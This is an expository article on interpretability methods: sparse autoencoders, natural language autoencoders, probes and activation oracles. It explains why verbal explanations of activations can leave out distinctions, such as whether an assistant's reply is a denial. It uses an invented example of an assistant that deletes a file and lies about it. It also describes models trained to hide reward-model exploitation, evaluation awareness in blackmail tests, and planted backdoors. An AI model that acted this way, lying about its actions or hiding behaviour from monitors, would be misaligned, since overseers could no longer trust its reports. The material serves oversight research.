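# Unverbalised signals in language models: sparse features that verbal explanations leave out, and automated labels for them

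## What sparse features, verbal explanations and feature labels are

An unverbalised signal in a language model is information that is present in the model's internal numbers but missing from a particular text. The text may be the model's own answer or a second model's description of those numbers. Two tools from interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network between input and output, are central to research on these signals. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites the internal numbers as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, and researchers call each entry a feature. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) turns the same numbers into a short passage of English, called a verbal explanation. A feature may differ sharply in strength between inputs even when their verbal explanations are the same.

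In an invented example, an office assistant built on a language model has deleted a spreadsheet, and a user asks where the file went. The assistant replies "I never touched it" in one run and "I deleted it this morning" in another. An NLA reads the model's internal numbers at the full stop of each reply and produces the same passage both times: "Short first-person reply in a workplace chat about a missing file; the sentence has just ended and an offer of help may follow." An SAE reads the same numbers, and its feature 20,417 has a strength of 6.2 on the denial and exactly 0 on the confession. Another language model, given other passages on which that feature is strong, proposes the label "denying responsibility".

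The internal numbers therefore differ between two replies with opposite meanings, but nothing in the verbal explanation indicates this. The feature's label describes the difference, perhaps correctly. But the feature might track only the word "never", and the label might have been based on passages that were all denials and happened to contain that word.

### Activations and features

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token position it keeps a vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), this vector encodes little more than the identity of the current token at the first layer, and by the last layer a fixed matrix can convert it into scores for every possible next token. An activation is the value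 of the vector at one layer and one position. In current models, it is a list of several thousand numbers.

A single unit in a network tends to respond to many unrelated concepts, so examining units one at a time tells an analyst little. SAEs rest on two hypotheses about why units behave this way. The first is that a network represents a concept as a direction in the space of activations. The second is that it represents more concepts than the space has dimensions by using directions that are almost perpendicular to one another. If both hold, an activation is a sum of a few directions from a very long list, and an SAE is meant to recover that list.

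Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, did this for Claude 3 Sonnet, a model that Anthropic released in March 2024, and their equations are a standard form of the method. Let $\mathbf{x}$ be an activation and $F$ the number of features. An encoder computes one number per feature:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{W}^{\text{enc}}_{i}\cdot\mathbf{x} + b^{\text{enc}}_i\right)$$

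ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. The resulting list $f_1, \dots, f_F$ is the sparse code. A decoder then rebuilds the activation from the code:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}^{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}_{i}$$

Training adjusts the weights $\mathbf{W}$ and the constants $\mathbf{b}$ to make this loss small, on average over many activations:

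$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\lVert\mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}_{i}\rVert_2$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term penalises every active feature, with a strength set by $\lambda$, and so pushes most of the code to zero. The penalty includes the length of each decoder vector because training could otherwise reduce it by shrinking $f_i$ and lengthening $\mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}_i$ to compensate. A feature's direction is its decoder vector rescaled to length 1, $\mathbf{d}_i = \mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}_i / \lVert\mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}_i\rVert_2$, and its strength on a token is $a_i = f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\lVert\mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}_i\rVert_2$. The reconstruction is then $\mathbf{b}^{\text{dec}} + \sum_i a_i \mathbf{d}_i$. In the invented case, the denial's reconstruction contains 6.2 times the direction of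 feature 20,417, and the confession's contains none of it. Many newer SAEs drop the penalty and instead keep the $K$ largest entries of the code, setting the rest to zero. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) describes this variant in its primer on SAEs.

Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on activations from the middle layer. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token. One feature responded most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and more weakly to other bridges and monuments. In the largest dictionary, roughly 65 per cent of the features were "dead", meaning that they were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. The reconstructions accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations, so the features missed up to 35 per cent of it. The activations for two groups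 of inputs may therefore differ even if a search of an SAE finds no feature that separates them.

A feature is a number attached to a direction, and the loss does not reward it for matching an idea that a person could name. Peng and colleagues therefore distinguish features from concepts, which are qualities that can be described in words. They call a feature "interpretable" only if its values track the presence or absence of a single concept. A feature label is a short description, such as "denying responsibility", of the concept a feature is thought to track. A language model usually writes the label after comparing texts on which the feature is strong with texts on which it is weak.

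### How a natural language autoencoder turns an activation into text

An NLA needs no dictionary and no labels, because English takes the place of the sparse code. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed the method at Anthropic and applied it to several Claude models. Slava Chalnev, in *Cycle Consistent Activation Oracles*, arrived independently at a close relative of it. The NLA consists of a verbaliser and a reconstructor. Both start as copies of the target model, the model whose activations are in question. A single round trip goes like this:

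1. The target model processes some text. The researcher takes the activation $h$ at one position of layer $l$ and rescales it to length 1.
2. The verbaliser receives a fixed prompt that asks for a description of a vector and contains one special token. A language model ordinarily looks up an embedding for each token, the vector that represents the token at the entrance to the network. Here $h$, multiplied by a constant, replaces the embedding of the special token.
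3. The verbaliser generates the explanation $z$, which consists of four or five short snippets of text.
4. The reconstructor, which keeps only the first $l$ layers of the target model, receives $z$ inside another fixed prompt. A learned affine map (multiplication by a matrix, then addition of a fixed vector) converts its activation at the last token into the reconstruction $\hat h$.

Šekrst and Geld (2026) explain in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the affine map is there because a network's state just after processing a description differs from its state while processing the original text. The reconstructor receives no information about the activation except $z$.

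In one example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a couplet whose first line ends with "grab it". At the line break, before the model had written any of the next line, the verbal explanations already mentioned "rabbit" as a rhyme. They also contained material with no basis in the prompt, including a line about someone wearing a white jacket.

Plain copies of the target model cannot do this job. The verbaliser has never been given a mid-network activation in place of an embedding, so its output is nonsense at first. Training therefore begins with a warm start. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cut snippets of text off at random points and recorded the activation at the last token. They then asked Claude Opus 4.5 to list the four or five features of the text that a language model would find most important for predicting what comes next. The verbaliser learned to produce these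 summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries. *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders*, which reports a set of retraining experiments, puts the number of snippets at about 500,000. Claude is given only the snippet, not the activation, so the verbaliser first learns to reproduce Claude's guesses about the text.

Reinforcement learning then takes over. The reconstructor continues with ordinary regression, each step moving its output closer to the true activation. The verbaliser cannot learn that way, because its own weights affect the error only through the words it happens to sample. It receives a reward instead:

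$$r(h, z) = -\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert_2^2$$

where $\mathrm{AR}(z)$ is the reconstructor's output. In the NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained for openly available models, the verbaliser samples a group of candidate explanations for each activation, and training makes the better-scoring candidates more likely.

This reward contains no term for truth or readability, so the verbaliser could write any string of symbols that the reconstructor could invert. In early runs without the warm start, some verbalisers drifted into garbled text while their reconstruction scores kept rising. Reinforcement learning therefore includes a Kullback–Leibler penalty, which grows as two sets of probabilities become more different. According to Šekrst and Geld, it compares the verbaliser's next-token probabilities with those it had just after the warm start, so drifting away from the style of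 Claude's summaries lowers the reward. The penalty slows the drift but doesn't stop it, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the quality of the writing declined steadily over training.

The usual score for an NLA is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h\rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert_2^2}$$

Here $\bar h$ is the mean activation and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over many activations. FVE is 1 when the reconstruction is perfect and 0 when it is no better than guessing the mean. The warm start alone typically reaches 0.3 to 0.4. After reinforcement learning, the NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.6 to 0.8. An independent run on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, reached 0.70 with a fifth of the documents Anthropic used to reach 0.75. FVE grows roughly with the logarithm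 of the number of training steps, so each further gain takes several times as much training as the one before.

At an FVE of 0.7, the remaining squared error equals 30 per cent of the activations' spread around their mean. This figure is an average over a large body of text and compares vectors with vectors, so it does not measure whether any particular distinction, such as the one between a denial and a confession, is preserved. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, notes that when both vectors have length 1, their squared distance is $2(1-\cos\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them. The score therefore depends only on direction, not on the length of the original activation.

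Each NLA also works at a single layer, which for the Claude models above was about two-thirds of the way through the network. The open NLAs on Hugging Face's *NLA Models* page have the layer in their names, for example layer 53 for Llama-3.3-70B and layer 41 for Gemma-3-27B. The choice of layer affected the explanations for one model organism, a model deliberately trained to have a known flaw or habit so that researchers can test detection methods on it. This model, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, was trained to exploit supposed biases in reward models, the models that score answers during training, and to hide that it does so. Explanations from an NLA just before the network's midpoint mentioned reward-model bias. Those from NLAs two-thirds of the way through often named individual biases but did not mention reward-model bias.

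An explanation also covers only one token position. The activation there can hold information from earlier in the text, since each layer draws on earlier positions, but the verbaliser receives only that vector, not the transcript. The verbaliser generates around 500 tokens for each activation, so explaining every position is seldom feasible, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical for transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens. Analysts instead choose positions or sample them at random, and they miss signals at the positions they skip.

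### Activation oracles, the logit lens and linear probes

Three other tools often appear in comparisons with NLAs. An activation oracle is a language model that answers a researcher's questions about an activation. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tune a copy of the target model on prompts that contain a placeholder token. After the second layer, they scale the activation $v$ to the length of the internal state $h'$ at the placeholder and add it to that state: $h' + \lVert h'\rVert\, v/\lVert v\rVert$. The training data consist of questions about a hidden system prompt (the standing instructions at the head of a conversation), yes/no questions about a text, and prediction of the tokens before or after the activation. In one test, the target models had been trained to give hints about a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent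 of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier interpretability method. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* describes a weakness it calls text inversion, in which an oracle can reconstruct the nearby text from the activation and answer from that text, without access to any deeper information in the activation. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) lists vague and invented answers among other problems.

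The logit lens requires no training. It treats a mid-network activation as if it came from the last layer, multiplies it by the model's own output matrix $W_U$ after the usual normalisation, and lists the $k$ highest-scoring tokens:

$$\mathrm{LL}_k(h) = \mathrm{top}_k\left(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h)\right)$$

The shortcut fails in early layers, where activations do not yet use the final layer's coordinates. Gurnee and colleagues correct for this with the Jacobian lens, which first multiplies the activation by a matrix. This matrix estimates how a small change at that layer alters the final layer, averaged over a thousand prompts. Both methods produce a list of single tokens.

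A linear probe computes one score, $w\cdot h + b$, from an activation $h$. A researcher fits $w$ and $b$ on labelled examples, such as true and false statements. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) uses the term for a linear decoder freshly fitted to an activation at a chosen layer and position. A probe can test only for a property that someone thought of beforehand. If it succeeds, the information is present in the activation, but the model may not use it.

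For a property known in advance, though, a probe is a demanding benchmark for a verbal explanation. Chalnev gave Qwen3-8B sums such as "4 * 7 =" and took the activation just before the answer. For problems with two-digit answers, a probe recovered the first digit every time. The first digit appeared in only 52 per cent of the verbal descriptions of the same activations, and even that figure overstates how well the descriptions captured it, because the decoder mostly produced numbers like 5, 10, 12 and 15 whatever the sum.

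### Three kinds of silence

Calling a signal unverbalised doesn't specify which text omits it. The deleted spreadsheet illustrates three ways a signal can be missed. First, the model's output can omit it, as when the assistant's reply, "I never touched it", leaves out the deletion. Second, the verbal explanation can omit it, as when the NLA's passage about a missing file leaves out the fact that the reply is a denial. Third, the explanation can include the information, but a judge (a person or language model that reads explanations and scores them) can overlook it. If the passage had included the words "at odds with an earlier file operation", a judge might still have answered "no" when asked whether the assistant was hiding something.

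Most published uses of "unverbalised" refer to the model's output. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) use it for an internal state that reflects recognition of a test but does not lead the model to acknowledge the test in words. They cite UK AI Security Institute figures showing that output alone is a poor guide to such recognition. When asked after the interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 identified test settings 45.5 per cent of the time, up from 12.5 per cent for Opus 4.5, but it mentioned them spontaneously only 2.3 per cent of the time, down from 11.0 per cent. An answer to a later question cannot prove what the model had recognised earlier. Donnelly and colleagues therefore built a model organism from Qwen3.5-27B that puts a section sign (§) in its final answer when it recognises a test but does not mention the test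 in its reasoning. This gives them a label for each prompt.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) apply the word "unverbalised" to decisions, and they do not examine the model's internals. They changed one attribute of an input at a time and looked for attributes that significantly shifted the model's decisions but that its written reasoning seldom cited as a reason. When Claude Sonnet 4 assessed loan applications, adding a sentence that gave the applicant a minority religion raised the approval rate by 3.7 percentage points. Where the decision flipped, 12.4 per cent of responses cited religion. The paper's cut-off is 30 per cent, so an attribute it calls "unverbalised" may still be cited in some responses.

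When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write of unverbalised evaluation awareness, they also mean awareness that is missing from the model's output. In their examples, the verbal explanation does mention it. In one safety test, Claude Opus 4.6 had the opportunity to blackmail an engineer and did not take it. Its reasoning did not mention suspecting a test, but an explanation of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". In the spreadsheet example, by contrast, the signal is missing from the NLA's text.

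Omissions by the judge are harder to isolate, because a single accuracy figure usually combines them with omissions in the text. Chalnev had GPT-5 read descriptions of activations and answer a question about the language of the original passage. It scored 50.7 per cent, close to chance, while a probe on the same activations scored 99.5. From that score alone, it was unclear whether the descriptions lacked clues or GPT-5 missed them. Chalnev then trained another version of the describing model on multilingual text, and the score rose to 78.5 per cent with the same judge, so much of the loss must have been in the descriptions. Results also depend on the judge's instructions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues counted an explanation that mentioned "MMLU-style" questions, after a well-known benchmark, as a sign of evaluation awareness, but not one that described a Nigerian exam answer. A judge with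 looser instructions would have found fewer explanations in the same set that left out evaluation awareness.

Whether a verbal explanation can substitute for the meaning of an activation depends mainly on what the explanation omits. In an example from Denamganaï, two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B, answered multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt, and another run without the hint showed whether it had caused the answer. A linear probe could detect the hint's causal role from the activations, but the NLA explanations of those activations never mentioned the hint. A reader with only the explanation cannot tell whether it left out a distinction or the activation never contained one, so the probe and the extra run were needed to reveal the omission.

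## Why an accurate explanation can leave out a distinction

A verbaliser can receive most of its reconstruction reward for an explanation that contains no false statements but omits a difference that a simple classifier could detect almost every time.

### A clear difference can account for very little variance

Suppose that a share $p$ of inputs belongs to one condition, such as denials, and the rest to another, such as confessions. Along one direction, the mean activations of the two conditions are a distance $\delta$ apart, and the activations in each condition spread around their own mean with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the explanation gives no clue to the condition, the reconstructor can do no better along this direction than guess the overall mean. That guess is $(1-p)\delta$ away from the denials' mean and $p\delta$ away from the confessions' mean. Compared with guessing the right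 mean each time, the omission adds an average squared error of

$$p\,(1-p)^2\delta^2 + (1-p)\,p^2\delta^2 = p(1-p)\,\delta^2$$

The omission can add at most this much error along that direction, and it may add less if other parts of the text indicate the condition. Dividing this maximum by the total variance $V$ of the activations gives the corresponding loss in FVE.

If the activations in each condition follow a normal distribution along the direction, a threshold halfway between the two means classifies a share $\Phi(\delta/2\sigma)$ of inputs correctly, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The classifier's accuracy therefore depends only on the ratio of $\delta$ to $\sigma$, and not on $p$ or $V$.

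An example shows how far apart the two measures can be. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scale every activation to length 1, so the total variance can't exceed 1. If $V = 0.5$, $\delta = 0.1$ and $\sigma = 0.02$, the threshold lies 2.5 standard deviations from each mean and classifies about 99 per cent of inputs correctly. When the two conditions are equally common, leaving out the difference increases the squared error by 0.0025, or 0.5 per cent of the variance, which would lower an FVE of 0.700 to 0.695. When $p = 0.01$, the increase is about 0.02 per cent of the variance, and the FVE falls to 0.6998. An NLA with an FVE of 0.7 already has a squared error of 0.15, which is 60 times the larger increase and about 1,500 times the smaller. A spread of 0.02 is not unusually narrow, since a variance of 0.5 shared evenly among 4,000 dimensions gives a standard deviation of about 0.011 in each.

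For many distinctions that interest an auditor, leaving one out would add even less error. About 95 per cent of the text that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used to train the Claude NLAs resembled pretraining data, and the rest came from transcripts of Claude models. A difference between two kinds of assistant reply arises mostly in those transcripts, so leaving it out adds only a small fraction of $p(1-p)\delta^2$ to the error averaged over all the training text.

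Space in the explanation is also limited, so a clause about the difference takes up tokens that could describe something else. Reinforcement learning can remove useless text quickly. In a retraining experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, the warm start trained the verbaliser to end every explanation with the same sentence about destroying Carthage. Reinforcement learning removed it from all explanations within 100 training steps. This is a more extreme case than a clause with a small benefit, because a fixed sentence gives the reconstructor no information.

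The calculation shows that the incentive to mention a difference can be weak, but not that verbalisers leave such differences out. A verbaliser may still mention a denial because the warm start taught it to summarise text, and a good summary of a denial would describe it as one. The two conditions may also differ along many directions, and the penalties for omitting perpendicular differences add up, which strengthens the incentive to mention them.

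Experiments on other kinds of network confirm that variance is a poor guide to what a network computes or what a classifier can recover. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to classify its inputs by two properties, one a simple linear function of the input and the other highly nonlinear. It classified new inputs perfectly on both, but in the layer just before the output, the linear property explained over 50 per cent of the variance and the nonlinear one only about 5 per cent. In computer vision, *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2024) reports that a classifier reached 45 per cent accuracy when trained on images reduced to the directions that explain 90 per cent of their pixel variance. With low-variance directions that explain only 20 per cent, it reached 55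 per cent.

Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, measured how well a probe could recover a property from a model's activations and how much that property contributed to the same activations. To measure contribution, they reconstructed the activations of variants of wav2vec2, a speech model, from a list of known properties of the recording, then removed one property at a time and measured how much the error rose. In the top layers of a variant fine-tuned to identify speakers, a probe could still recover which speech sound was being made with reasonable accuracy, but phonetic information contributed almost nothing to the reconstruction. The measured contributions depend partly on how richly the researchers encoded each property, so the exact ranking of properties is less certain than the gap between the two measures.

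SAEs have the same weakness in principle, because their loss also contains a squared error. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) points out that such autoencoders favour high-variance features and may neglect others that matter to a model's computation. But an SAE has up to millions of dictionary entries in which to represent minor differences, whereas a verbaliser has four or five snippets of text.

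### Identifying an activation and describing it truly

The variance argument concerns how much a distinction improves the reconstruction. Šekrst and Geld raise a more basic problem, which is that reconstruction tests whether an explanation is sufficient but not whether it is faithful. This problem would remain even if every distinction greatly improved the reconstruction. In their terms, an explanation is sufficient if the reconstructor can recover the activation from it, and faithful if the role it gives the activation is the role the activation actually plays in producing the output.

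One example is an explanation with two clauses. The first says that the activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second says that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first clause may be enough for the reconstructor to locate the activation. If so, deleting the second leaves the score unchanged. Replacing the second with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, changes the score only to the extent that the new words move the reconstructed vector. A false clause gets the same score as a true one if both move the vector to the same place.

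A true explanation can also leave out a distinction. In an earlier experiment that Šekrst and Geld discuss, Claude Haiku 3.5 had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. An internal feature for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin", and when researchers replaced that feature with one for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". Both "the state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" correctly describe the intermediate step. If a reconstructor recovers only Texas from either phrase, both receive the same score, although only "the state where Dallas is" indicates how the model got from the question to the answer.

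Some evidence suggests that reconstruction favours true claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from explanations and measured the rise in reconstruction error. Deleting true claims raised the error more on average than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the text raised it more than deleting unrelated false ones. Both trends were noisy. Šekrst and Geld argue that a claim's effect depends on how close it is to the right region of activation space, and that true claims matter more only because they tend to be closest. If the effect depended on truth itself, deleting a related false claim would raise the error no more than deleting an unrelated one. They also note that all the deleted claims were about the input text, so the experiment did not test any claim about the model's processing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that the rate of false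 claims stayed roughly flat throughout training, which fits Šekrst and Geld's interpretation because a reward that strongly favoured truth should have lowered that rate.

Editing an explanation can change what the model does, which suggests that the descriptive words are connected to something the model uses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in one explanation and "rewarded" to "penalised" in others, then used the resulting shift in the reconstruction to steer the model's output in the expected direction. Šekrst and Geld accept these results but deny that they vindicate the reconstruction score. They argue that the edited word directs the reconstructor to a different region of activation space. In their view, researchers learned what that region does by steering the model and observing its output, and a misleading word for the same region would have reconstructed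 the activation just as well.

The reply and the answer are compatible, because reconstruction does not replace the separate test of editing an explanation and then steering the model. Šekrst and Geld propose this test as a routine check. The analyst edits a clause and marks it as unverified if the reconstruction stays the same. If the reconstruction changes, the analyst steers the model with the difference and compares its behaviour with what the clause predicts. This check helps little with omissions, because an explanation that leaves out a distinction has no clause about it to edit. An analyst who adds one must already suspect that the distinction exists.

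### Relabelling and rival accounts

Denamganaï proves a formal limit on what reconstruction scores can guarantee. If a verbaliser swapped the words "denial" and "confession" in every explanation it wrote, and its reconstructor swapped them back before rebuilding the activation, every reconstruction would stay the same. But someone who took the explanations at face value would mistake every denial for a confession and vice versa.

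The general version covers any one-to-one relabelling $\sigma$ of the texts that a verbaliser can write. If $\mathrm{AV}$ is the verbaliser and $\mathrm{AR}$ the reconstructor, the relabelled pair makes the round trip

$$(\mathrm{AR}\circ\sigma^{-1})\circ(\sigma\circ\mathrm{AV}) = \mathrm{AR}\circ\mathrm{AV}$$

The relabelling cancels, so any score that depends only on the round trip, including FVE, stays the same. A companion proposition concerns monitorability, which is how well a reader of the explanations can rank a true account of the activation above false ones. Changing the words for a fixed reader has the same effect as keeping the words and changing how the reader interprets them. Monitorability therefore depends on whether the reader and the NLA attach the same meanings to words. For any reader who relies on those meanings, some NLAs have identical reconstruction scores but different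 monitorability, so no FVE, however high, guarantees that the reader can tell true accounts from false ones.

These results show what is possible. The warm start and the Kullback–Leibler penalty both pull a verbaliser towards ordinary English, and Denamganaï notes that reconstruction and monitorability may still be correlated among the NLAs that training actually produces. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing explanations, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. FVE fell only slightly, so the reconstructor was not relying on exact wording. But a swap of meanings, such as between denials and confessions, would survive paraphrase and translation, because the reconstructor would still map a French text about a "denial" to a confession.

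Denamganaï's other main point, which concerns omission more directly, is that NLA training does not include a set of alternatives that the explanation must rule out. In studies of how artificial agents develop a shared language, a speaker often has to describe a target so that a listener can pick it out from such a set. If the alternatives differ from the target in one detail, the message has to include that detail. The NLA loss compares each reconstruction with a single activation, so it does not directly require the explanation to exclude a rival account, such as "the assistant is admitting what it did" when the assistant is denying it. Squared error does penalise a text that confuses two activations, but only in proportion to the squared distance between them, which may be as small as in the calculation above.

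Denamganaï predicts that readers will be able to use an explanation to recognise which activation it describes, but not to tell a true account of that activation from a similar false one. Denamganaï gives no proof of this conjecture, but experimental results on two open models are consistent with it.

### Good reconstruction from false or invented text

Retraining experiments on Qwen2.5-7B show that the reconstruction score only loosely constrains the text. In one of them, which Denamganaï cites, Claude wrote deliberately false summaries for the warm start instead of its usual ones. After the warm start, this NLA had an FVE of 0.33, compared with 0.61 for a standard one. By the end of reinforcement learning, the scores were 0.68 and 0.70. The first NLA's claims about the text were still almost all false, and a judge model rated only 0.7 per cent of them plausible. The standard NLA also became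 less accurate as its reconstructions improved, with the share of its claims rated plausible falling from 21 per cent after the warm start to 7.6 per cent.

In another run, the warm start taught the verbaliser to quote the last 64 tokens of the text instead of writing a summary. The reconstructor reached an FVE of 0.81 when given the real tokens, but the verbaliser was poor at recovering them from the activation, so the round trip scored only 0.19. Reinforcement learning raised this to 0.67, level with the standard NLA trained for comparison, but the finished verbaliser still did not quote accurately. For a passage in which a web developer warned a television network about a rival firm, it wrote about someone searching for a reliable web developer, with the correct final token but most of the details wrong.

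This may be partly because a few correct elements account for most of the score. Claude usually gave the final token correctly even when instructed to write falsehoods, and an NLA whose warm start kept only the last paragraph of each summary, the one about the final token, reached an FVE of 0.67. The false claims may also have varied with the topic in a way the reconstructor learned to use. In either case, three very different styles of text gave almost the same score. These were small runs on one older model, and the quotation run was a quick experiment, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger NLAs.

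### Three reasons a fact may be missing

An explanation can leave out a fact because the verbaliser omitted it or because it was already missing from the activation. The verbaliser reads only the activation, so the explanation cannot hold more information about the input, or about what the model did with it, than the activation does. Denamganaï adds that for facts the conversation determines, such as whether the user asked about trademarks, the activation cannot hold more information than the transcript does.

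*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) distinguishes three reasons an explanation can omit information. The activation may not contain the information, training may not reward the verbaliser for reporting information that is present, or the verbaliser may not yet have learned to report it even though training rewards doing so. The paper bases this distinction on 12 training runs with Qwen3-8B, which tracked several kinds of information through 500 steps of reinforcement learning. Every kind became easier to recover from the explanations during the first 100 steps, then the trends diverged.

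Two test scores stopped improving at that point, and changes to the training method did not affect them. One measured whether explanations revealed that a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, and the other measured whether they revealed the age of a blog's author. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations may contain little more information on either. Whether a hint caused an answer depends on what the model would have done without the hint, which a single activation may not record. The author's age was harder to infer from the text than a book's historical period or a writer's native language, even for the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8.

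By contrast, explanations revealed a book's historical period and the techniques the model might have used to solve mathematics problems less often as training went on, although the reconstruction reward kept rising. The information must have been available, since earlier versions of the same verbaliser had reported it. Bazzani and Mossing's explanation is that details more useful for reconstruction displaced it, as the variance argument would predict. The problem may be worse for information at other layers or positions, because describing it may not help the reconstructor rebuild the one activation it is scored on.

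Explanations continued to improve steadily at revealing a secret word that the model had learned to conceal and at naming a concept that researchers had injected into its activations. This suggests that training rewarded the verbaliser for reporting such information and that the verbaliser was still learning to do so.

The causes call for different remedies. More training could help with information that the verbaliser is still learning to report. It could worsen the omission where the reconstruction objective favours other information, so there the objective would have to change. Information absent from one activation may be available at another layer. For six of the secret words, the same NLA was more successful with an activation from an early layer than with one from layer 24, the layer on which Bazzani and Mossing had trained it.

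A flat trend alone cannot show that information is absent, because a verbaliser would also fail to improve if training never rewarded it for stating that information. In Denamganaï's experiment, which was similar to the hint test, a linear probe found information that the explanations left out. The two results do not contradict each other, since the models and prompts differed, but they show why a flat trend should be checked with a probe on the same activations.

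### Information that may not fit into words

An explanation might omit information that is present in an activation and useful for reconstructing it, because the verbaliser has no way to express that information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise this as a speculative concern and give the example of a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger in the input sets off. A model with a backdoor may be unable to state its trigger even though methods that examine its internal workings can detect it. They are unsure whether an NLA would reveal safety-relevant information held in such a form. This problem does not appear to have limited their audits, although an auditor would find such an omission hard to notice.

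Research on Gaperon, a family of language models with planted, harmless backdoors, suggests what such a signal might look like. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines an 8-billion-parameter version in which a nine-token Latin phrase makes the model switch from English to French. In the middle layers, the trigger's signal persists in directions perpendicular to the one that ordinarily represents French, so a search of those layers for signs of French would miss it. The model processes the signal like ordinary French only near the output. The study did not test an NLA, so it is unknown whether a verbaliser could describe the signal.

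SAEs may do better here because a dictionary entry needs only a direction, without a word for what it represents. Describing what a signal does is still harder than detecting it, because even a highly selective feature may have one of several roles. *LLM Forensics* (2026), which uses SAEs to map the same family of backdoors, warns that such a feature may respond to the trigger text, track an output language that the model has already selected, or merely occur alongside one of these.

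A backdoor trigger is a somewhat odd example of information that words cannot express, since anyone who knows the Latin phrase can write it down. The model lacks a way to get from its internal state to the phrase, but training might provide one. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) defines "backdoor self-awareness" as a model's ability to state its own trigger correctly when the prompt does not contain it, and aims to develop that ability.

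*Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) considers the possibility that a model draws a distinction for which no human concept exists. Even if researchers had full access to the activations and the model tried to report everything relevant, they might get only an indirect account, such as a list of the inputs that activate the representation, the representations that resemble it, and the effects of changing it. An SAE feature could still separate two conditions along such a distinction, but no short label would describe the feature accurately.

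## Finding features that differ between two conditions

An SAE may contain a feature for a distinction that a verbal explanation leaves out, but researchers still have to find it among tens of thousands of others. They usually run the model on two groups of inputs that differ in one property and compare how strongly each feature activates in each group.

### The procedure

1. Build matched pairs. Each pair has one input from each condition, and the two should agree in topic, length, format and, if possible, wording. "I never touched it" and "I deleted it this morning" make a poor pair, because a feature for the word "never" would separate them. It is better to use "I never touched it" twice, once after a log in which the assistant deletes the spreadsheet and once after a log in which a colleague does.
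2. Choose the tokens. The model should read the whole conversation, since a denial is false only in context, but the comparison should normally cover only the reply. Earlier tokens either are the same in both inputs, and so dilute the difference, or contain the words that set up the two conditions.
3. Pool the strengths. A feature has a separate strength on each token, so the analyst reduces these to one number per reply, usually the mean or the maximum. The maximum preserves a feature that is strong on a single token, but a long reply has more chances of a high value than a short one.
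4. Compare each feature across conditions. For feature $i$ and pair $j$, let $D_{ij}$ be the pooled strength in one condition minus that in the other. A paired t-test computes $t_i = \bar D_i/(s_i/\sqrt{n})$, where $\bar D_i$ is the mean difference, $s_i$ the standard deviation of the differences and $n$ the number of pairs. The p-value is the probability of a $t_i$ at least this far from zero if there were no real difference.
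5. Correct for the number of tests. With 65,536 features and a cut-off of 0.001, chance alone would produce about 66 false findings. The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable risk of any false finding, usually 0.05, by the number of tests, which here gives a cut-off of $7.6\times10^{-7}$. Holm's version applies that cut-off to the smallest p-value, divides by one test fewer for the next, and stops at the first failure.
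6. Check on held-out data. The features with the largest differences in one sample owe their rank partly to luck, so the analyst selects them on one part of the data and measures them again on another.

The order of pooling and encoding matters too, because the encoder replaces negative values with zero. Suppose that before this replacement a feature's value is 6.2 on one token of a reply and −0.5 on each of the other 99. Encoding every token and then averaging gives 0.062. Averaging the activations first gives −0.43, which the encoder replaces with zero.

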